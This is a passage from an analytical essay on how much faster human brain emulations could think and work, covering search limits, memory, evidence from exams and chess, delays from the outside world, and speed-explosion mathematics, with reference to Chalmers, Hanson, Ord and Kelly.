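| With the cube of size | Comparing every set of three pages | 10 times as many pages | 100 times as many |
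| Doubling with each item | Trying every setting of a row of on/off switches | 10 more switches | 20 more switches |

A million-fold speed-up would therefore help an archivist enormously, but someone who had time to try every setting of 30 switches could now do the same for only 50. The gain is even smaller for routes. A person who checks one route a second needs 42 days to check every order of visiting ten towns. Running a million times faster, she could check every order for 15 towns in that time, but 16 towns would take 242 days.

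Knowing a method that is certain to work can help very little. Hutter points out, for example, that a perfect chess player would follow every possible line to the end of the game, which is computationally infeasible. In a conversation with Deutsch and Walker, Steven Pinker similarly says that many problems have so many possible solutions that even the most powerful computer could never consider them all.

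A better mind doesn't usually search faster. It ignores more of the bad options. Suppose a problem takes n steps, and at each step one solver has to consider b options while a more able solver can narrow them to a. If both try everything they can't rule out, the less able solver needs a speed-up of

s = (b / a)ⁿ

to finish at the same time. With b = 10 and a = 3, a ten-step problem requires s of about 170,000, so a million-fold speed-up is more than enough. A twenty-step problem requires about 29 billion. The fast, less able solver can keep up on problems of up to 11 steps and falls hopelessly behind after that.

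Real solvers learn as they go, which is the best reason to expect more from time than this calculation suggests. Someone who spends fifty years on a problem may discover rules that cut ten options to three, and from then on she is as good as her rival. How much she gains depends on whether her method keeps improving. Hutter notes that in realistic learning problems, many AI programs level off short of the best possible answer, however much computing they get. An emulation that levelled off like this would gain little from most of its extra centuries.

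Without a deadline, a solver can complete even an exhaustive search, as long as it survives to finish. But *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) notes that solving a problem may be necessary to preserve the conditions in which anyone can go on solving problems. If such a problem isn't solved in time, it never can be. A mind's speed can then determine what it ever achieves, even if no one has set a deadline.

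### Fixed memory and external notes

A mind with M bits of memory can be in at most 2ᴹ different states. If its program is deterministic and it receives no input, it must return to an earlier state within 2ᴹ steps and then repeat the same sequence of states forever. Running it faster only makes the repetition start sooner.

No realistic speed-up would bring a human emulation to the point where it had to repeat itself. A simple model of the brain might need 1.3 petabytes, or about 10¹⁶ bits, so the number of possible states would have about 3 quadrillion digits. Any new experience from outside would also interrupt the loop.

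Vinge suggests that a much looser kind of repetition would set in sooner. He thinks a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like "a repeating tape loop than a person". At s = 1,000,000, three thousand subjective years take about 26 hours. Vinge gives no calculation, and nobody has lived long enough to test the idea, but a person with a full memory could plausibly keep forgetting old discoveries and making them again.

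She could avoid some of this by taking notes. If she adds N bits of notes to her own memory, the combined system has up to 2ᴹ⁺ᴺ states, and N can keep growing. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works this way. It has a small, fixed set of internal states, and it is universal because it can also write on an unlimited tape. One commenter on Deutsch objects that people have finite memories and so can't be universal. Another replies that we can create more memory as we need it, which is true as long as we have somewhere to put it.

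A fast emulation could easily store everything she wrote. At s = 1,000,000, if she wrote one page per subjective hour, she would fill a million pages in an outside hour, which is about 3 gigabytes of text. But rereading them at one page a minute would take her almost two subjective years without a break, so she would need good summaries and an index.

Notes also help people work around the small number of items they can hold in mind at once. A proof may have a thousand lines, but each usually depends on only a few earlier ones, so someone who can hold four items in mind can check the proof line by line. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, similarly argues that computers allow "externalized deductions" free of the limits of short-term memory.

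A person can check every line of a proof without understanding why it works. A commenter on Deutsch says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time, he could probably work out a certain value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, and still have no grasp of the result. Another says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic without knowing their purpose, but could not have worked the rules out again if he forgot them. He concludes that any understanding would belong to the combination of person and pencil. *The nature of properly human mathematics* (2022) treats this as a question about the limits of science. It tries to make sense of "understanding" a proof, and to estimate both human abilities and the complexity of what mathematicians study.

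Where the understanding is matters to a mathematician who has to see the whole proof in order to think of the next one, but not to someone who only wants a correct proof. Suppose an idea depends on how eight facts fit together, and no smaller group of them gives any hint of it. A mathematician who can't hold all eight in mind could write down 100 facts and examine every group of eight on paper. At a minute each, the roughly 186 billion groups would take her 354,000 years, or 129 days at s = 1,000,000. With 1,000 facts, the same search would take 46 million years even at that speed.

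Mathematicians rarely work like this, because they invent concepts that pack several facts into one. Eight items then become three or four, which a person can hold in mind at once. If people can always find such a concept, then a small working memory slows them down but doesn't limit what they can eventually understand, and Deutsch is right. Mathematicians have often found one, but we can't conclude from the history of mathematics that people always can, because the ideas nobody managed to simplify in this way are not in the history books.

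### Improving a mind that nobody understands

So far the design of the mind has stayed fixed. An emulation's owners can run it faster and copy it without understanding it. To improve its design, they must either know what to change or try changes on copies and keep the ones that help.

Chalmers doubts that emulation is a path beyond human intelligence. He compares it with having children, the method we already use to create human-level minds. He argues that a more accurate emulation would be no cleverer, just as better sex would not make our babies geniuses. Going beyond the human level would require another method, though large groups of emulations might help to find it.

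The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objects that nobody could design a mind better than ours without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers answers that evolution and machine learning can produce intelligence without either. Human brains did evolve without anyone understanding them, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Only beings that evolved intelligence can consider the question, and we may have evolved it through extraordinary luck. Chalmers gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role partly for this reason.

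Speed and copying would help a great deal with trial and error. Suppose one change in 10,000 improves an emulation, and each test takes a subjective month. A hundred copies at s = 1,000 could run 100,000 tests in an outside month and find an improvement about every three days. But if an improvement requires two changes that are useless separately, perhaps only one pair in 100 million will work, and the same copies would take about 83 outside years to find it. This is the exhaustive search again, and understanding the brain would shorten it. Many of the failed copies would also be people with damaged minds.

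Chalmers considers the possibility that human minds are at a local peak, where small changes offer no easy path to anything better, but doesn't find it very plausible. He expects intelligent designers to go beyond "hill-climbing", which improves a design in small steps, to "hill-leaping", which jumps to a distant and better one. But engineers who don't know why the current design works would be guessing almost at random where to leap.

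Another critic, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, argues that no method of improvement can go on without limit. Chalmers accepts this but says that a method only has to work for a little while, since the more intelligent minds it produces will find new methods. This assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, progress could stall early. In one of his examples, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, which multiplies to only about 21% in total, however many generations follow. Chalmers says he has no conclusive argument for the thesis and that his case may largely depend on it.

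A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks suggested that if we could train a teacher who was better than any other at teaching teachers, each generation should surpass the last in a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suspects that the brain's limited capacity would lead to diminishing returns. An emulation that tried to improve itself only by studying might run into the same limit, however fast it studied.

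Chalmers also argues that speed and numbers might be enough without a better design. He imagines a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years, and says it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. A team of emulations would need a speed-up of about 160 million to match this. Each emulation would need the peak output of well over a million LineShine supercomputers, and the project's physical experiments would still take as long as they did in 1945.

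The comparison with dogs is also doubtful. If the being consisted of ordinary human minds, a physicist with enough patience could follow a slowed-down recording of its reasoning, whereas no dog could follow ours at any speed. The being would still outperform us by an enormous margin.

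## What people do with more time to think

Nobody has sped up a human mind, so the closest evidence comes from people who had more time than usual in an exam, at a chessboard or over a long life. For a self-contained task, a later deadline has the same effect as a faster mind. But most experiments extend the time by only 50% or 100%, so they are a poor guide to s = 1,000.

### Exams with more time

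Mandinach, Bridgeman and colleagues (2005), in *The Impact of Extended Time on SAT Test Performance*, analysed the results of 1,929 American high-school students who were randomly assigned to take parts of the SAT, a university entrance test, with standard time, time and a half or double time. Among those without learning disabilities, students with middling scores on an earlier test gained the most from time and a half, scoring about 43 points higher in maths and 29 higher in the verbal sections, on scales from 200 to 800. High scorers gained about 18 verbal points, while low scorers gained almost nothing. Mandinach and colleagues think the low scorers lacked the knowledge to answer more questions, however long they had.

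Middle and high scorers did no better with double time than with time and a half. But students with double time had no separate limit for each section, which may have made it harder to pace themselves. They also used little of the extra time. Those without learning disabilities had three hours for 90 minutes' worth of questions, but reported spending an average of 109 minutes on them. Their scores didn't count towards university entry, so they had less reason than usual to keep checking their answers.

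Hessinger, Bridgeman and Cline (2003), in *Effect of Extra Time on GRE Quantitative and Verbal Scores*, found a smaller effect in a much larger sample of 15,948 people taking the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. Time and a half added only about 7 points each to verbal and quantitative scores, again on scales from 200 to 800. Unlike on the SAT, lower scorers gained slightly more than others on the quantitative part. ETS's *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test* reports that about 300 prospective graduate students wrote better essays on average in 60 minutes than in 40, and that self-described slow writers gained no more than fast ones.

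*Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 studies and found that the benefit of extra time depends on how tight the original limit was and on whether people know enough to use the extra time. In one study, 10-year-olds did better on a writing task when they had three days instead of 30 minutes, but 13-year-olds did not. A few studies found that extra time lowered scores, possibly because people changed right answers to wrong ones.

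Most of these tests measure schooling as well as reasoning. Psychologists often set no time limit for Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores still differ widely, because the puzzles get harder and most people eventually reach some they can't solve. But people usually stop within an hour or two, so the results don't show what they could solve in a year.

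The experiments also gave people more time to answer questions but no time to study. A student who has never learned trigonometry may gain nothing from 15 more minutes, but she could learn a lot of it in a month. At s = 1,000, a subjective month takes 43 minutes, so an emulation with a textbook could learn the subject during a one-hour exam.

### Chess at different speeds

Chess players make similar decisions under very different time limits, and a computer program can judge the quality of each move. Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared top grandmasters' games at six editions of the Monaco tournament, where players had less than 30 seconds a move on average, with classical games between the same players at about three minutes a move. They generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice, a pawn being the usual unit of advantage. The players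 made 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in the fast games and 5.02 in the slow ones, according to Gobet in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*.

Players made about 27% fewer blunders when they had at least six times as long to think. Chabris and Hearst considered this difference substantial, but Gobet disagrees. He argues that if grandmasters relied mainly on searching through possible moves, such a large cut in time should have hurt them much more. He thinks they rely mostly on recognising familiar patterns, which is quick. He also points out that a few players may have made most of the blunders, and that the count leaves out the small errors that decide many top-level games.

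If each further sixfold increase in time removed 27% of the remaining blunders, a thousandfold increase would reduce them from 5.02 to about 1.5 per 1,000 moves. Nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far.

Evidence from elite players also suggests that thinking time has a small effect. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) found that Garry Kasparov's rated skill was only slightly lower when he played several strong opponents at once, which left him far less time for each move. In the 2018 world championship, Magnus Carlsen had a quarter of the usual thinking time in the tiebreak games. *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) suggests he plausibly played better in them than in the 12 longer games, though a single match is weak evidence.

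Ordinary chess players do much worse when they are about to run out of time. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) found that the average move on Lichess, an online chess site, was 0.60 pawns worse than the best one when players had more than half their time left, and 1.36 pawns worse when they had less than 5%. But players short of time may also face harder positions.

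To separate these causes, Dziwniel and Lu trained a model to imitate human moves using both the position and the clock, then changed only the time shown on the clock. In the most time-pressured positions, people blundered 11.6% of the time. The model blundered 11.4% of the time with the real clock and 9.0% when the clock showed plenty of time. If the model imitates people accurately, time pressure caused only about a fifth of these blunders. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) similarly reports that in three-minute online games, a small increase in a position's difficulty affects the blunder rate more than a large increase in available time.

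According to Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions*, professional players make worse moves on average when they think longer, even in positions that are equally difficult by objective measures. This doesn't show that thinking longer does harm, because players choose when to think longer and probably do so when they are unsure.

*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) analyzed 106,391 chess moves. Players were about 9 percentage points less likely to depart from a chess program's choice of move for each extra hour left on the clock, but about 2 points more likely to do so for each extra minute they spent on the move. Having more time therefore seems to help, even though the moves that take longest tend to be worse.

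Good players also know when further thought is worth the time. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed over 12 million online games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. They used a chess program to find positions where a deep search gave a better move than a shallow one. Players thought longer in these positions, and stronger players did so more consistently. An emulation without this judgement could waste much of its extra time.

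### More thinking and more learning

According to Gobet, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot said that the world champion Max Euwe understood a chess position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes. Running the amateur's mind 180 times faster would have given him those 15 minutes of thought in five seconds, and he would still have understood the position less well than Euwe. Euwe's advantage came from years of practice and probably from unusual talent. An emulation of an amateur, given decades of subjective time, might therefore gain much more from studying chess than from analysing that one position.

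Gobet likewise doubts that people can make up for missing knowledge by searching harder. Studying also has a lasting benefit, because if the emulation later returns to normal speed, it loses the extra time for each move but keeps what it has learned.

Schut, Russek and colleagues found that online chess players learn more when they think for longer and when their experience is more diverse (*Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking*). A fast emulation would have plenty of time to think, but might run short of new experience. An emulated chess player could get more by playing against its own copies, but an emulated doctor would still need patients.

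### Growing older without a body

People normally age as they spend years learning. *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (Hartshorne and Germine, 2015) combined results from 48,537 online participants with scores from standard intelligence and memory tests. Some abilities began to decline around the end of high school and others in people's thirties, while some did not peak until their forties or later. In general, processing speed and reasoning about unfamiliar problems peak earlier than vocabulary and general knowledge. Differences between generations may explain part of this pattern, because the study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they aged.

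An emulation could escape some of this decline. As people age, their brains shrink and their blood vessels stiffen, and diseases such as Alzheimer's may destroy neurons. An emulation's builders would have no reason to simulate this. The emulation of an 80-year-old would start with whatever damage the scan recorded, but that damage need not get worse. If bodily ageing also causes the slower processing that Salthouse links to poorer memory and reasoning, the emulation would avoid further slowing too.

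Experience may cause another part of the decline. Ramscar and colleagues (2014), in *The Myth of Cognitive Decline*, argue that older people often respond more slowly because they have more knowledge to search. Their computer models reproduced some of this slowing by learning more, without any deterioration. An emulation could not escape this effect by moving to better hardware. In living people, experience and bodily ageing increase together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

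### How much a mind can store

In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated how much information people retain from activities such as reading and looking at pictures. He concluded that they take in about two bits a second and, allowing for forgetting, accumulate about a billion bits (125 megabytes) in a lifetime.

Estimates based on synapses are far higher. Bartol and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity*, measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They calculated that each synapse could store about 4.7 bits through its size. If the same is true of human synapses, the 100 trillion in a human brain could store 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes. This is 470,000 times Landauer's estimate.

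Landauer estimated how much people can show they remember, regardless of how many synapses it takes. The synaptic figure is a physical capacity, much of which the brain may use for seeing and moving, or for storing the same memory in many places. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that a brain has room for 470,000 lifetimes of memories. New memories might also interfere with old ones long before the brain runs out of space. These estimates leave open whether an emulation would start having trouble remembering new things after two hundred subjective years or two million.

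### Whether a fast mind would burn out

Vinge imagined a mind locked in a house, with little access to outside information and captors who thought a million times more slowly. He guessed that the mind "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time". At that speed, three weeks are about 57,000 subjective years. He also thought that a mind of fixed capacity comes to resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years. If he was right, the mind in the house would start repeating itself long before it burned out.

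The table shows how little outside time even the longest human experiences would take.

| Experience | Subjective time | Outside time at s = 1,000 | Outside time at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest single spaceflight | 437 days | 10.5 hours | 38 seconds |
| Albert Woodfox's solitary confinement | About 43 years | 16 days | 23 minutes |
| Longest documented human life | 122 years | 45 days | 64 minutes |
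| Vinge's tape loop, taking "a few thousand years" as 3,000 | 3,000 years | 3 years | 26 hours |
| Vinge's burn-out, taking "a few weeks" as three | 57,000 years | 57 years | 3 weeks |

Valeri Polyakov made the longest spaceflight, on the Mir space station in 1994–95. *Mental Performance in Extreme Environments* (Manzey, Lorenz and Poljakov, 1998) reports that his mood and some of his test results worsened in the first weeks, then recovered and stayed stable for the rest of the flight. But Polyakov was a carefully selected volunteer with crewmates and regular contact with the ground.

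Solitary confinement is closer to Vinge's locked house. Many prisoners in it develop anxiety, depression or hallucinations, sometimes within weeks. But Albert Woodfox, who spent about 43 years in solitary in Louisiana, wrote an acclaimed memoir after his release in 2016. His case shows that an exceptional person can keep a working mind through decades of isolation, but not that most people would.

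Isolation can therefore harm people early, and the harm seems to depend heavily on whether they have company and something to do. A solitary emulation at s = 1,000,000 could suffer serious harm within seconds, since four subjective weeks take 2.4 seconds. With companions running at the same speed, it might cope as well as Polyakov did. These cases don't show what would happen after thousands of years, because even Woodfox's confinement lasted less than a thousandth of the time Vinge's burn-out would take.

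The economist Robin Hanson expects a different problem within an ordinary human lifespan. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulations, he argues that minds become less flexible as they gain subjective experience, even if their hardware never ages. He compares them to large computer programs, which become harder to change as programmers keep adapting them to new uses. His remedy is to retire an emulation when it becomes too inflexible and start again from a copy saved when it was younger.

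Ramscar and colleagues' work gives this some support by suggesting that experience alone can slow people down. But responding slowly is different from being unable to adapt, the comparison with software is only an analogy, and nobody has observed an old mind in a brain that hasn't aged.

If Hanson is right, running an emulation faster gives its owners many careers in a row instead of one very long one. If an emulation stays flexible for 50 subjective years, those years pass in 18 days at s = 1,000 and in 26 minutes at s = 1,000,000. Its replacement can read any notes it leaves but must relearn whatever they leave out. The owners could save a later copy, which would keep more of the learning but have fewer flexible years left.

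Twenty successive copies of the emulated translator, each working for no more than fifty subjective years, could spend a thousand years in total on her undeciphered script. Restarting her this way would keep her mind flexible, but if deciphering the script takes a familiarity that builds up over centuries and that nobody can write down, no copy would ever finish.

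## How the outside world slows a fast mind

The emulated translator could spend a thousand subjective years on her undeciphered script because everything she needs is in the computer with her. Most work also involves people, machines or living things that don't speed up with the mind. For a mind running s times faster than normal, a delay of w seconds in the outside world lasts s × w subjective seconds.

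| Delay | Outside time | Subjective wait at s = 1,000 | Subjective wait at s = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal between continents | 100 milliseconds | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes |
| A person's reply | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| A meeting | 1 hour | 6 weeks | 1.1 years |
| A short experiment | 1 day | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| Making a batch of computer chips | 3 months | 250 years | 2,500 years |

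In the passage Milan quotes, Bostrom's emulation has time to order a replacement teacup while the first is still falling. If the shop delivers the next day, the emulation waits 27 subjective years for it.

The emulated mind need not experience those years, because its operators could pause it or run it slowly until the cup arrives. Hutter points out that, to the mind itself, being slowed down has the same effect as its surroundings speeding up. Pausing prevents boredom and saves computing, but it doesn't make the cup arrive any sooner.

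### A body and surroundings at the same speed

A human-sized robot arm might take half a second to reach for a cup. At s = 1,000, that is more than eight subjective minutes. The emulated brain would expect to feel the arm move almost as soon as it sent the command. Since learned movements depend on prompt feedback, the emulation would be close to helpless in such a body.

A smaller body would respond sooner. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calculates that the body a fast emulation could naturally control shrinks in proportion to the emulation's speed, to about a millimetre tall at a speedup of s = 1,000. To the emulation, gravity would seem weaker and wind stronger. A body 1.7 millimetres tall falls its own height in about 0.019 seconds, which would feel like 19 seconds at that speedup, whereas a person falls their own height in about 0.6 seconds.

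For most purposes it is easier to simulate the body too, in virtual surroundings that run at the same speed as the emulation, so that a simulated hand closes on a cup when the brain expects it to. Other emulations can share these surroundings. Company matters because isolation can harm people within weeks, but each intelligent companion needs about as much computing as the emulation itself.

The companions also have to be nearby. Suppose a conversation feels natural if a signal can travel to the other person and back within a tenth of a subjective second. Light covers 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, so at s = 1 the other person can be up to 15,000 kilometres away. At s = 1,000 the limit is 15 kilometres, the figure Hanson gives, and at s = 1,000,000 it is 15 metres.

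A virtual environment cannot supply facts about the world that nobody has put into it. An engineer could test a bridge there, because the relevant physics is well known. A biologist could watch a virtual cell age, but she would see only what followed from the program's rules, and would have to check those rules against real cells.

Starting the simulation from more basic physics would avoid some of this problem but require far more computing. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a human brain molecule by molecule would take 10²¹ times as much computing as an emulation based on electrophysiology. Although a laboratory mouse is smaller than a human brain, simulating one in that much detail would still take vastly more computing than emulating the biologist studying it.

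### How much faster the work gets done

Computer engineers have a formula, Amdahl's law, for a program that can run only partly faster. It applies equally well to a worker. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, of which a share p is thinking and the rest is waiting for the outside world. Speeding up the thinking by a factor of s reduces the total time to (1 − p) + p/s, so the overall gain is

gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

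The gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. Nobody has measured the share of thinking in these jobs, so the table uses assumed values to show how the formula works.

| Worker | Assumed share of thinking | Gain at s = 10 | Gain at s = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologist | 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Programmer | 80% | 3.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Mathematician | 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

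The biologist waits for cells to grow, and the programmer waits for test results and users' comments. The mathematician occasionally needs an answer from a colleague in the outside world. The first tenfold speed-up gives the biologist most of what she could gain, and the next hundredfold adds almost nothing unless she changes how she works.

Even the mathematician spends most of her time waiting. If a project used to take her 1,000 hours, 990 spent thinking and ten waiting for her colleague, the thinking now takes just under one outside hour, but the waiting still takes ten. Cutting the wait by one hour would therefore save her about as much time as making her thinking instantaneous.

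She might do other work in the meantime, just as a fast programmer could write another part of the program while a test runs. This increases their total output, but it produces a particular result sooner only if the other work contributes to it.

### Kelly's objection and the reply

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. The answer depends on data that do not exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years to produce them. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer models do not remove the delay, he says, because researchers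 must test the models at the pace of the things being modelled.

In The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly suggests that clever people are prone to overestimating what intelligence alone can do because they credit their own success to it. He disputes the claim that a superhuman AI could cure ageing within days of being switched on, though he doesn't deny that it would speed up science.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that a better thinker might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. It gives examples of inventions whose pieces were available long before anyone put them together. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody used them to discover cells until the seventeenth century. The reply also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels.

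The history of lenses supports the reply, at least for discoveries that mainly required somebody to have the idea. The example of recognising Napoleon from 42 pixels supports it less well. People can do this because they have already seen thousands of faces and several pictures of him, so they still needed the data but had collected it earlier.

The reply also has an arithmetical point in its favour. If better planning divides the waiting time by k, the gain becomes

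gain = 1 / ((1 − p)/k + p/s).

If better planning lets the biologist with p = 50% and s = 1,000 run a hundredth as many experiments, and her waiting falls in proportion, then k is 100 and her gain rises from 2 to about 182. Better planning without the speed-up would give a gain of only 1.98. She needs both for a large gain, because each shortens only one part of her work, either the thinking or the waiting.

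*Think Twice* is about minds more intelligent than ours, and an accelerated biologist is only faster. But she has time to plan very carefully, since a subjective year of analysing old data and designing the next experiment takes less than nine hours in the outside world. She might then need a hundredth, a half or nine tenths as many experiments, depending on how much she can learn from the old data. Neither side offers a way to estimate that.

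She could also run experiments in parallel. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each. A thousand experiments can take as little time as one if none depends on another's results. Extra equipment doesn't save time when each experiment depends on the one before, so reducing the number of experiments from a thousand to ten would matter most there. Running fewer experiments doesn't shorten any single one, however. A study of whether a drug extends the lives of mice still takes a couple of years, because that is how long mice live.

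### One fast emulation or a thousand copies

If an emulation's processing needs are proportional to its speed, the hardware that runs one emulation at 1,000 times real time could instead process a thousand copies in real time. The copies would need more memory, however, because speeding up an emulation doesn't increase how much it has to store at any moment. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, an emulation at twice the speed needs about twice the processing power but around the same memory. On the lowest estimate for a human brain, the fast emulation would need 1.3 petabytes of memory and the thousand copies would need 1,300 petabytes.

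| Task | One emulation at s = 1,000 | 1,000 copies at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in 1,000 one-hour steps, each using the last | 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| 1,000 unrelated one-hour translations | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1,000 one-hour conversations with people outside | 1 hour if it can hold them all at once, 6 weeks if it can't | 1 hour |

In principle the fast emulation could hold all the conversations at once. While one person takes ten seconds to reply, it experiences 2.8 hours, enough to give ten subjective seconds to each of 999 others. But every ten subjective seconds it would have to remember the troubles of a different person, whom it last spoke to nearly three hours earlier. The copies would have ordinary conversations, and each could sit in a different room with its own robotic body.

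When the work is all thinking, one fast emulation has an advantage over many slower copies. It can do separate tasks one after another in the time the copies take to do them side by side, and it finishes sooner when each step depends on the one before. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) similarly argues that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

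Researchers working at the same time can lose some output to duplicated work, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes effect" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In a common model of research, L researchers working at once produce as much as L^λ working without duplication, with λ at most 1. If λ were 0.7, a value chosen only for illustration, a thousand copies would do the work of about 126. A single fast researcher avoids this loss but may have to wait longer for experiments that the copies could run themselves.

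A fast emulation also keeps everything it learns in one mind. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, argues that people cooperate inefficiently because they have to put their ideas into words, while the parts of one large machine could share them directly. The emulation would have a similar advantage over a team of its copies in designing a complicated program, since it could notice a conflict between two parts of the program without having to discuss them with anyone.

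A faster mind also ages faster in outside time. If Hanson is right that minds lose flexibility with experience, a mind with fifty good subjective years would use them up in about 18 outside days at a thousand times normal speed. Copies running at normal speed would last fifty years. Hutter adds that a larger society may produce more inventions per outside year, but he sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more individuals take part.

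### The speeds emulations would choose

Hanson's book describes an economy in which emulations compete for work and pay for their own hardware. He expects the cost of running one to be roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. *Scales*, a chapter of the book, attributes this to the brain's parallel design, but adds that the limit could be lower if energy and cooling are the main constraint. If he is right, a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed in that range, so the choice of speed depends on the work.

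Hanson thinks emulations would typically run at about 1,000 times human speed. The economy he describes doubles in size every few weeks, so the jobs of slower emulations would change before their careers ended. A three-week doubling would last 57 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed, about the length of a career, but less than six years at 100 times.

Faster emulations can keep track of more tasks, so he expects managers and programmers to run fast. One very fast programmer, or a small team, might spend a subjective lifetime on a single piece of software. Slower emulations would do fewer tasks, but better. Retired emulations could run very slowly, which would be cheap, but they would be exposed to more outside history and its dangers in each subjective year.

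Emulations that talk to one another need to run at similar speeds, and Hanson predicts that speeds would cluster, with each cluster about eight times faster than the one below. Emulations would usually run faster during leisure than at work. A worker who rested for 12 subjective hours at eight times her working speed would be away for an hour and a half by her colleagues' clocks.

These predictions are more precise than the evidence allows, and Hanson says he chose some of his assumptions for simplicity. The 1,000-fold figure depends on how fast the economy he imagines grows. The reasons for choosing different speeds are more reliable because they follow from distance, coordination and the pace of physical work.

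Hanson also calls it a myth that faster minds would do much to raise the rate of economic growth. He expects rapid growth mainly because factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines.

### The speed explosion

Others expect fast minds to make progress accelerate without limit, because they could design the computers that make them faster still. In the "speed explosion" that Chalmers describes, every doubling takes the designers two subjective years, so the outside time halves with each round:

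2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After n doublings, the total is 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and takes this wording of it from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Solomonoff's own model is more about the number of artificial computer scientists than their speed. Cheaper computing makes more of them affordable, and they make computing cheaper still. Under his main assumptions, their number becomes infinite about 11 years after their computing power matches that of the human computer science community. He adds that such infinities usually mean the equations are no longer valid.

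When Yudkowsky presented the doubling argument on a mailing list, Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as smartness and that the argument needed more detail. Yudkowsky (1998) later said he had meant it only to illustrate positive feedback and didn't consider the scenario plausible.

In 2008 Yudkowsky worked through it again for chip engineers who run on the chips they design. If computer speed grows as eʸ, where y is the subjective time spent on research, then

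dy/dt = eʸ, so y = −ln(C − t),

which becomes infinite at the finite time C. Even a long period without progress would hardly delay it. If the engineers were stuck for ten subjective years at s = 1,000, less than four outside days would pass. But Yudkowsky also assumes that their robotic hands and sensors get faster along with them, so that experiments and factories never hold them up.

A former Intel engineer, commenting under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, thinks computers from ten years in the future would let Intel design chips hundreds of times faster. But he says developing the manufacturing process requires a lot of physical experimentation, much of which would not speed up.

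Now suppose that making the new chips adds a fixed m years to every round. After n doublings, the total time is

4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + n × m.

The first part still approaches four years, but the second grows without limit. The table assumes that manufacturing takes three months.

| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | Years without manufacturing | Years with three months per round |
|---|---|---|---|
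| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.88 | 5.13 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 6.5 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 4.000 | 9 |

Ord calls the time for one round of such a feedback loop its "generation time". His paper is about AI systems that help to build their successors, but the mathematics is the same for emulated engineers. He proves that growth can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. This cannot happen if there is a minimum generation time, however short, even if the improvements get bigger each round, because only a finite number of finite improvements fit before any given date.

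Generation times can even shrink towards zero without fitting infinitely many generations into a finite time. If the rounds take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, a thousand rounds take 7.5 years and a million take 14.4, and the total grows without limit. If manufacturing time halved in every round, as the thinking time does, the sum would converge again, this time to 4.5 years, but factories would have to become a million times faster in twenty rounds.

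The assumption that each doubling in chip speed takes the same amount of thinking is also doubtful. Ord notes that continued improvements in computer chips have required more and more labour. If each doubling took twice as many subjective years as the last, engineers whose own speed doubled each time would still need two outside years for every round, even with instant manufacturing.

Growth can still be very fast even if it can't be infinite. If manufacturing each generation takes three months, the time between doublings falls from 27 months to 15, then 9, and approaches three. Ord expects a similar pattern in general, with growth accelerating while the generation time falls, becoming a fast exponential once it stops falling, and leveling off as the technology approaches its limits. At one doubling every three months, speed would increase sixteenfold each year until it leveled off.

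## Whether a faster emulation has more experience, and whether that counts morally

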